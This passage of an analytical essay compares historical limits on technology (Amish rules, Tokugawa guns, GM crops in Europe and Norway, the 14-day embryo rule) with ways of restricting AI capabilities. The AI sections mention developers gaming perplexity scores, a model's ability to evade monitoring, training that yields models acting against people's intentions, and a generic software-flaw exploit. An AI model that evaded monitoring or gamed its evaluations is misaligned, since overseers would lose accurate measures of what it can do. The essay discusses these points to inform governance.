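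A basic measure would compare what each district's Ordnung permits with what its members do. Researchers could record the rules, survey members anonymously about their phones and internet access, and repeat this every few years. If phone ownership or internet access rose while the rules stayed the same, the limits would be eroding, even if members kept reaffirming them before communion.

Whether the rules still serve their purpose is harder to measure, but possible. Churches want their rules to keep families together and neighbours dependent on one another, so useful data would include how often people visit each other, eat with their families, work near home and help with each other's bills. Because districts change their rules at different times, researchers could compare those that had just accepted a device with similar ones that had not yet accepted it. Steady visiting and mutual help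 after the change would support Ems's view that members are adapting, while a decline would support Kraybill's worry about shrinking authority.

Other useful evidence would be how often churches withdraw a permission and whether members comply. Some districts persuaded members to exchange cell phones for bulkier ones that could only make calls, which is hard to explain as simply giving in to market pressure. If rules only loosened, and always where money was at stake, that would suggest the pressure was weakening the limits.

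The retention rate of 85 per cent or more mostly describes people who spent at least part of their childhood before smartphones were common. Fast mobile internet began to spread after 2007, and a child born that year turned 19 in 2026, about the age at which young Amish people decide whether to join the church. Retention figures will become more informative as people born later make that decision.

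## Did countries that refused a technology hold out against trade and rivals?

A country that refuses a technology still has to feed and defend itself, so it is a harder test of the competition argument than a sheltered Amish district. The best-known example is Japan, which supposedly gave up guns for more than two centuries. Europe and Norway have refused most genetically modified crops while trading with countries that grow them. Britain set a limit on embryo research that many of its scientific rivals copied.

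### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a Dartmouth English professor, made the Japanese case famous with his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises the story. A nobleman bought two guns from Portuguese sailors in 1543, and Japanese gunsmiths copied them so successfully that the country could land 40,000 gunners in Korea in the 1590s. The samurai, or hereditary warriors, resented a weapon that a peasant could quickly learn to use. From 1603, the Tokugawa shoguns (military rulers) took control of gunmaking and permitted only a tiny output, and people gradually stopped using guns. After an American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country and eventually rearmed. Perrin thought the case proved that people can control technology.

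Japanese historians reject most of this account. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto, 2018), an article with almost the same title as the book, draws on their research to show that guns remained common in the villages. In 1745 the 955 households around Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, and by 1836 they had 586. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. Even after the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, a new lord gave the surviving rebels back the guns his predecessor had confiscated.

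The shoguns mainly restricted the use of guns against people. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to settle disputes over land or water with guns, bows or spears, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, so protesters fired guns only as signals. Villages themselves monitored who had guns, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became ceremonial objects for the ruling warriors and farm tools for commoners, who used them against boar and deer.

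Perrin was partly right. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, and it had declined steeply by about 1700. lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post sympathetic to Perrin, quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth's view that the government deliberately ended firearms manufacture and innovation, and that peace alone would not have done so. But gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, so output there rose for decades after Perrin says the decline began. Astroth's claim about innovation has better support. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, from 1643, but it never spread.

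The limit Japan kept on guns was therefore narrower than the one in Perrin's book. For about two centuries people rarely shot at each other and hardly improved their guns, although perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation. Evasion was common. In one survey, officials in the Kishū domain counted just under 7,000 guns kept for hunting and protecting crops, and confiscated 8,013.

Competitive pressure was weak for most of that time. Japan fought no foreign wars, and from the 1630s it restricted contact with outsiders to a few tightly controlled channels. The shoguns also suppressed competition between the lords. Each lord had to spend long periods in the capital, Edo, at ruinous expense, and leave his wife and heir there as hostages. Lords could not buy new guns from the official gunsmiths without the shogunate's approval. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, an outside authority penalized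 defection. For similar reasons, Watt doubted that a closed feudal society at peace could show that technology is controllable.

People in Japan had begun to use guns as weapons again before the Americans came. From the 1840s villagers increasingly used them against outlaws and gangs of landless men, whom the authorities could no longer control. Foreign warships then made the country's old matchlocks look inadequate, and the shogunate and the lords rearmed. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) describes the fighting that accompanied the shogunate's fall as Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries.

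The corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory of competition, since Japan's military technology stagnated while rivalry was absent and changed quickly when it returned. But the case is weak evidence either way on whether a country can renounce a useful weapon while its rivals keep it, because Japan never renounced the gun and faced no serious rival for two centuries.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

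The European Union has had to maintain its limits on genetically modified crops while trading openly with the countries that grow them. It stopped approving new ones in October 1998, without passing a law to do so. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

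The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In September 2006 its panel found that the EU had applied a general halt to approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that six countries had banned particular products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified foods were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale. The EU had little to repeal because approvals had resumed two years earlier.

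European governments then gained a firmer legal basis for refusing. Under a directive of March 2015, a country can opt out of growing a modified crop that the EU has approved as safe, for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. By that October, seventeen countries had opted out, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The trade ruling had made it harder for governments to refuse by delaying decisions, but few modified crops were planted as a result.

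The main exception is an insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. It protects against the corn borer, the pest that also made modified corn popular with Amish farmers. At its peak in 2013, it covered nearly a third of Spain's maize fields. This supports the competition argument, because the limit was weakest where the technology was most useful to farmers.

Europe's livestock farmers have always been able to use modified crops as feed. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, most of it from countries where nearly all soya is modified, and shops can sell the resulting meat, milk and eggs without a label disclosing the feed. In 2015 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to let individual countries refuse modified food and feed as well as cultivation, which many members thought unworkable in a single market. Because Europe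 refused to grow these crops but still used them, it avoided what would probably have been the most expensive part of a complete refusal.

The EU did lose some research. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States because many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. European farmers were better protected than laboratories because they had subsidies, tariffs on some products and customers who preferred unmodified food.

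Newer gene-editing methods make the limit harder to maintain. They can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species, and the result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants were still subject to the law on genetically modified organisms. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (17 June 2026) reports that members have adopted looser rules.

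According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the law will treat plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced like ordinary plants, once officials have verified that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes will remain under the existing rules and need a risk assessment and authorisation. The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, which will be no earlier than the summer of 2028.

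Supporters openly cited competition. Jessica Polfjärd, who led the work in Parliament, said it had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported.

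The law keeps more of the old limit than either side's reaction suggests. At Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. Nearly all modified crops grown worldwide have one or both traits. Twenty-eight years after approvals stopped, Europe has therefore relaxed its rules for a new kind of plant but kept them for the kind people originally objected to. This is selective adoption in the full sense, although competition clearly influenced what Europe chose.

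### Norway's test of social benefit

Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, the use of a modified organism must be ethically justifiable as well as safe, and officials must give considerable weight to whether it benefits society and promotes sustainable development. Officials can therefore reject a harmless product because nobody needs it. Of the public rules in these four cases, this is the closest to the Amish test.

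Norway is not in the EU but belongs to its single market, under terms that let it prohibit genetically modified products the EU has approved. Ministers have prohibited several, including herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. By the early 2020s the only modified plants they had approved for sale were carnations, imported as cut flowers, and nobody grew modified crops commercially. The number of refusals probably understates the law's effect, because a seed company has little reason to apply if it expects to be refused.

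By then the limit had lasted three decades, but it had faced little pressure. Only about 3 per cent of Norway's land is farmed, high tariffs protect many of its farm products, and oil and gas provide much of its income. Seed companies also had few varieties to offer for its short, cool growing season.

Salmon farming is more exposed, since Norway exports most of its salmon. The industry feeds its fish Brazilian soya that suppliers certify as not genetically modified, and generally pays extra for it. This refusal is stricter than the EU's, and the industry has prospered. But the industry has been unusually profitable, and the extra cost may be partly an investment in its reputation, since some customers want unmodified feed.

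Norwegians have argued about reform since gene editing became practical. In 2018 the country's Biotechnology Advisory Board proposed sorting organisms into levels, with notification to officials being enough for small changes that could also occur naturally. In 2023 most members of a government committee favoured easier approval for some gene-edited organisms, while a minority wanted to keep stricter controls. The EU's new law adds to the pressure because once neighbouring countries treat some edited plants as ordinary ones, Norwegian inspectors will find it much harder to tell which shipments contain them.

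### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, scientists had no agreed rule about what they could do with human embryos in the laboratory. An American advisory board suggested a 14-day limit in 1979. In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. A researcher who keeps an embryo past 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, can go to prison for up to ten years. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, an embryo can normally no longer split into twins, so some people regard its appearance as the start of an individual.

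Warnock wanted a limit that nobody could misunderstand, and days are easy to count. She did not claim that an embryo's moral status changes overnight. About a dozen countries eventually adopted the limit by law, and others, including China and India, put it in guidelines, though no treaty required them to.

The 14-day limit also helped scientists, because accepting it let them reassure the public and keep working on infertility and inherited disease. In 1985 the House of Commons had voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have outlawed embryo research, though the bill never became law. Researchers had a reason to defend the limit and to report a colleague who broke it, because a scandal might have ended research before day 14 as well.

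For its first quarter of a century, however, the rule prohibited something almost nobody could do, because embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for more than about a week. The limit first mattered in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both teams stopped because of the limit, but the previous 26 years are very weak evidence that researchers would obey the rule when tempted to break it.

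Pressure to relax the rule began almost at once. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit. Britain's fertility regulator supported the same change in 2024, but only Parliament can alter the British limit.

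Scientists also found permitted ways around the limit. Chinese teams grew monkey embryos for up to 20 days in 2019, and by 2023 researchers were assembling stem cells into structures that resembled human embryos at about day 14. These models reduce the need to break the rule, but they may also defeat some of its purpose if they come to resemble embryos closely enough to raise the same moral questions.

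The campaign to change the limit started when scientists everywhere became able to go further, so competition between countries does not explain its timing well. Rivals had been free to adopt looser rules since 1990, and the United States never had a federal law imposing the limit on private research. Curiosity and the hope of understanding miscarriage may have been enough to motivate the campaign, which suggests that a limit can weaken without any rival gaining an advantage.

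### Collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes more than a dozen cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, several countries gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered came to nothing. He thinks people underestimate restraint because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace in public memory. He later put his working list at about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis.

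Maas's list includes very different kinds of events. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, not because they had decided to reject them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol also stored far more energy than the batteries of the time. He also counts a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which the research on village guns contradicts. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish and that some of these technologies were too expensive or seemed unlikely to work.

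AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The group had investigated three cases by October 2023, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering were on a longer list of plausible cases it had not investigated.

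*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarised the three cases. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists prevented most experiments. Many countries restricted nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, nobody ran a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods. Earlier challenge trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

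These sums are large, but the people who refused might never have received them. A drug company would not have earned the trillions that an earlier end to the pandemic was worth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A benefit spread across the whole world also gives nobody an advantage over rivals, so these cases hardly test Dafoe's theory.

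The vaccine case offers some evidence about rivals. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. The West had the best medical research and could take longer. The nuclear power case resembles that of European feed imports. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and has since bought a good deal of electricity from France, which generates most of its power in nuclear plants.

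The taboo against research on cooling the planet depended heavily on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Outdoor experiments remained rare, so the restraint on them lasted longer.

All these collections have a selection problem. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picks a promising example of resistance. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. That would require a count of failed attempts, which nobody has made. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the success rate would be 50 per cent with 160 failed attempts, but 9 per cent with 1,600.

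A list of successes cannot identify their causes. Even if every lasting limit covered something easy to see, visibility might not have helped, because just as many limits on visible things might have collapsed. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* partly avoids this problem by including failures. Canada banned margarine in 1886 to please dairy farmers but gave up the ban in 1949. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code crossed borders too easily. Sandberg still chose his examples by hand, though he is more careful than most about old stories and calls the supposed Ottoman ban on printing highly debatable.

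None of the bans Sandberg compared was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body both decides on the ban and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

### Conditions that accompany lasting limits

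The table sets the four cases against the conditions that seem most relevant to competition. "Defecting" means using the technology while others hold back.

| Case | Advantage from defecting | Visibility of breaches | Protection from competitors | Agreement among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: guns as weapons | Low during peace, very high after 1853 | Moderate; many hidden guns | Strong until 1853 | Imposed on the lords; none with foreign powers |
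| EU: growing modified crops | Modest for most farmers, higher in parts of Spain | High for the older crops, low for some edited ones | Partial: subsidies, tariffs, imported feed | None with the main exporters |
| Norway: modified plants | Low | High for the older crops, low for some edited ones | Strong for farming, weaker for salmon | None with the main exporters |
| Embryos after 14 days | None until 2016, then mainly scientific | Fairly high, through licences and publication | Little needed | Similar rules in many countries, without a treaty |

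Of the possible reasons the limits held, a low advantage from defecting has the most support. It was present in all four cases for most of the time that the limits held, so comparing the cases is little help in judging what would have happened without it. Comparisons within a case are more useful. Spanish farmers planted modified maize where the corn borer was bad, and Japan rearmed when foreign ships made better weapons valuable.

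In two or three cases, countries found it easier to maintain a refusal because breaches were visible. A laboratory test can detect an older genetically modified crop, and scientists can hardly become famous for an experiment they have to hide. Gene editing is a natural test of this explanation, because it made some breaches harder to detect and the EU then loosened its rules. The difficulty of detection may not have been the deciding factor, though, since critics of the old rules also thought it made no sense to regulate two identical plants differently.

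Japan and Norwegian farming were the most clearly protected from competitors. The EU had less protection, and importing feed was an important substitute. Norway's profitable salmon industry is the only example here of a business that refused a technology while exporting most of its product, and a single case is very little to generalise from.

Agreement among rivals has the least support. The shoguns imposed restraint on the lords by force, which no government can do to the rest of the world. The embryo rule spread voluntarily, but mostly while countries gave up nothing by following it. Nuclear weapons are a harder test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the postwar American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. On their account, the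 later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the two superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from acquiring the bomb. Even then, the superpowers kept their own weapons.

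## Can AI capabilities be screened one at a time?

A government that refuses a modified maize can identify the seed by its name and maker, and cars, guns and telephones are just as easy to identify. A general-purpose AI model does not come in separate parts that a community could accept or refuse in this way.

AI capabilities are hard to screen one at a time partly because developers do not add abilities such as translation and coding separately. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. A program that gets better at predicting chemistry textbooks, court judgments and computer code will pick up some chemistry, law and programming without anyone deciding on each subject.

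People can also reach the same model by many routes. It may have its own website and telephone number, and also run inside a word processor or a customer service line that doesn't name it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, people can run and change it on their own computers. An Amish family could limit its telephone use by moving its only telephone to the end of the lane, but a school that blocks a chatbot's website may still have the same model in its office software.

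### One skill, two kinds of user

Suppose a hospital uses a program that opens patients' files. The programmer set aside space for 1,000 characters of notes but forgot to make the program check their length. If a file contains 1,200 characters of notes, the extra text spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully written file can make the computer run instructions hidden in that text. An AI model can find this flaw by reading the code, noticing that the check is missing and working out what a long file would do. A technician can use that finding to add the check, and a thief can use it to write a file that exploits the flaw.

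The technician and the thief still have overlapping needs after the model has found the flaw. The technician needs a harmful file to test the repair, and the thief can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was, then attack hospitals that have not installed the repair. A model that refuses to write harmful files will hinder both.

Who gets the model first may matter more. If a hospital's program has 100 flaws and the model can find 90, the hospital can use it early and repair all 90, so a thief with the same model would find no flaws to exploit. A thief with a newer model that finds those 90 and five more could still break in through the other five. Early access therefore helps defenders only if they install the repairs and attackers do not get stronger models soon afterwards.

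### Forbidding particular uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, not the models themselves. As adopted in 2024, it listed eight prohibited practices, and the bans took effect in February 2025. The prohibited practices include building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

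The rule on emotions resembles the Amish practice of allowing a technology in some settings but not others. An employer or a school may not use AI to infer people's feelings from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A market researcher may still use the same software on volunteers. Lawmakers evidently wanted to protect people who cannot easily refuse, and they could do so without banning the software everywhere.

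The EU AI Act's bans on particular uses do not go out of date when a better model appears, because they apply to the purpose a system is used for. They are hard to enforce, however. A manager could upload a recording of a job interview to an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the candidate seemed nervous, and the candidate would probably never find out. Fines also deter a company with customers in Europe much better than a thief abroad. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, where competitive pressure is likely to be strongest.

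### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Some developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks also explain when developers will test for these capabilities and how the results will affect their decisions about the model.

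In one test, novices carry out a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. The result can be hard to interpret. Suppose there are 20 novices in each group, and two succeed without the model and five with it. The success rate with the model is more than double the rate without it, but with seven successes in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about one time in five. Testers can also underestimate a model if they do not find the best way to use it.

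A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold usually keeps the capability and adds protection around it, such as tighter security for the weights or filters that block suspicious requests. It may also delay the release. Although the developer tests capabilities one at a time, it has to accept or refuse the whole model. Companies may not stick to their thresholds when a rival is ahead, and even those that do will test only for dangers someone has already identified.

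### Leaving material out of the training data

Developers would come much closer to refusing a single capability if they could stop a model from learning a dangerous subject. Several teams have tried this by filtering the training text.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the text and others on a version without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

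The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of this training, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search engine might.

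Filtering worked less well in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), where Anthropic researchers reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge by only about a third. The two teams used different filters, models and tests, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual words and phrases from the training data weakened medical ability as much as removing whole documents, and did less damage to abilities they wanted to keep. The method worked better as models grew. At the largest size they tried, an ordinary model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the filtered model in medicine. This is encouraging because most methods of control look less secure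 as models improve, but the largest models in the study were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Filtering training data probably works better for keeping a model from helping to make pathogens than for keeping it from finding software flaws. Making a pathogen requires particular facts that appear in a limited number of documents. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software, such as a missing check, mostly requires understanding what a program does, which a model also needs to write good programs. A model could therefore still find the flaw even if its developer had removed every article about hacking from the training data.

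### Limiting the whole model

In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, an approach that does not depend on separating capabilities. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards.

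Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. They call it the "closest approximation of model IQ", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

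A tester calculates perplexity by giving the model a text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token that came next. For a text of *t* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(−1/*t*). A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would score 2.

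Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that, in base 2, this is the average number of bits needed to store each word using the model's predictions. Storing the example sentence takes eight bits with the weaker model and four with the better one.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70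 in less than five months.

A limit on the whole model has a clear advantage over a list of dangerous capabilities because it also covers abilities nobody has thought of, but it can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. A company that stopped at a score of 0.70 would forgo whatever better tutoring and medical research lay beyond that point, along with any better hacking. Nor could anyone say in advance which abilities those would be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of building superintelligence, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Because the proposal can't select among capabilities, it is closer to a series of general halts than to selective adoption.

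Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's loss figures, but objected to relying on them for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and the developer's software rewards good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through.

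thezvi notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this effect in 19 models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on an index of capability, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. If the same holds for the leading private models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

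Kaplan also thinks companies could make their scores look worse while giving up almost nothing. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the words in the test that contain Z, so its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. An inspector might catch crude tricks by training the model briefly on ordinary text before testing it, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. Even honest scores are difficult to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

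Even when no one cheats, perplexity can mislead, because it does not always favour the more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. For example, one model might give the right word a probability of 0.6 three times out of four and 0.01 the other time, while another always gives the right word 0.4 and some wrong word 0.5. The first model's top choice is usually right and the second's never is, but the second has the better (lower) perplexity, about 2.5 compared with 4.6.

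Kaplan also objects that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are specific capabilities, so even supporters of limiting the whole model would test some abilities separately.

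### Eighteen months of assessment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time skilled people take to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment took at least 18 months, long enough for the length of tasks the best AI models can do to double five times. If they could do one-hour tasks when a committee asked for the study, their successors would be doing 32-hour tasks when it was delivered. The polygraph study took nine months, which would still allow a nearly sixfold increase. Even if task length doubled only every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months.

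This doesn't mean the models would be 32 times as capable. METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a certain length if it succeeds half the time, which may be good enough for a first draft of a program but not for hospital equipment. METR (2026) also points out that the figure doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. The figure comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

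Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing scale measures how much better one model is than another the way a thermometer measures how much hotter one day is than another. On the index Ivanov used, the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, or 25 points in 18 months. That sounds much smaller than 32-fold, but both figures could describe the same models. Neither figure measures how many more people could build a weapon or how many more pupils would learn algebra.

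The comparison is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to study each new model thoroughly before deciding on it, but it matters less for decisions about what AI may be used for. If a legislature spends 18 months deciding whether employers may use AI to read their workers' emotions, a new model released in that time will not change the question much.

### Decide by category, then make exceptions

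In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a 2026 Front Porch Republic essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about technology, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary life. She finds it hard enough to manage a laptop and a smartphone. She says she cannot wisely judge every new form of AI, and she expects that most people who try will give up. She suggests that people first decide whether AI broadly belongs in a certain part of life, and only then consider particular products. The Amish made this kind of general decision long ago when they rejected owning cars, which left them free to consider when they might ride in one.

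Her main example is education. She thinks the encyclical's emphasis on digital literacy could lead schools to adopt AI before asking what role it should have. A school could instead admit AI with carefully chosen exceptions, or allow it little influence in the classroom, again with exceptions.

Suppose a school chooses the stricter rule and excludes AI by default. When a company offers an AI essay coach in September and a better one in January, the school does not have to evaluate either, so rapid progress no longer overwhelms it. It can spend its time on a few exceptions, such as live captions for a deaf pupil or translation for a child who has just arrived in the country. A school that admits AI by default must examine each product that might deserve an exception, usually after pupils have begun to use it.

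Under the stricter rule, some pupils would go without a tutor that might have helped them, and those whose parents can't help with homework would probably lose the most. The school can't see what pupils do at home, where a chatbot can write an essay in seconds, so it would have to set more graded work in class.

"AI" is also a much vaguer category than "car". It could include the spelling checker, the search engine and the software that draws up the timetable. The Amish car rule offers some help here, because it was based on what the Amish wanted to protect rather than on the machine. A school could similarly ban machines from doing work that pupils are supposed to learn from doing. That would rule out using AI to write essays but still allow it for captions and timetables. Teachers could also apply the rule to future products.

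Lane's approach therefore seems workable for schools, and probably for other bodies with a fairly clear purpose. It is less useful to a government deciding whether a company may train a more capable model, because the model's abilities will cut across whatever categories the government chooses.

### Which Amish controls work for AI

The Amish control technology partly through customs and devices, such as pared-down phones and computers, that make some uses easy and others awkward. The table lists the nearest equivalents for AI.

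| Amish control | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | A pilot in a few schools, or early access for selected users | The supplier runs the model and can withdraw it | People have downloaded the weights, or the supplier changes the model during the trial |
| Removing features | Switching off web access or voice; filtering training data | The feature is an add-on, or the ability depends on particular facts | The ability grows out of general skills |
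| Limits on place | Approved accounts, computers and rooms | A small group shares the rule and can see whether members keep it | The same model is available by telephone or in another product |
| Power that runs only some machines, such as compressed air | A narrow model trained for one task | The task is well defined, such as reading X-rays | People want a general assistant |

Trial periods carry over best to AI, at least for particular uses. A school can try a tutoring program for a term and then stop, if it has kept its old textbooks and lesson plans. But the trial has to be short, so it cannot reveal the slow changes in family life that an Amish district watches for over several years. Nobody can end a trial once the developer has published the model's weights.

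Narrow models deserve more attention than they get. A clinic that buys a model trained only on X-rays does not have to worry that somebody will use it to write malicious code. But general models still exist, so choosing a narrow one does more to keep its users from temptation than to protect anyone from attack.

### What experiments could settle

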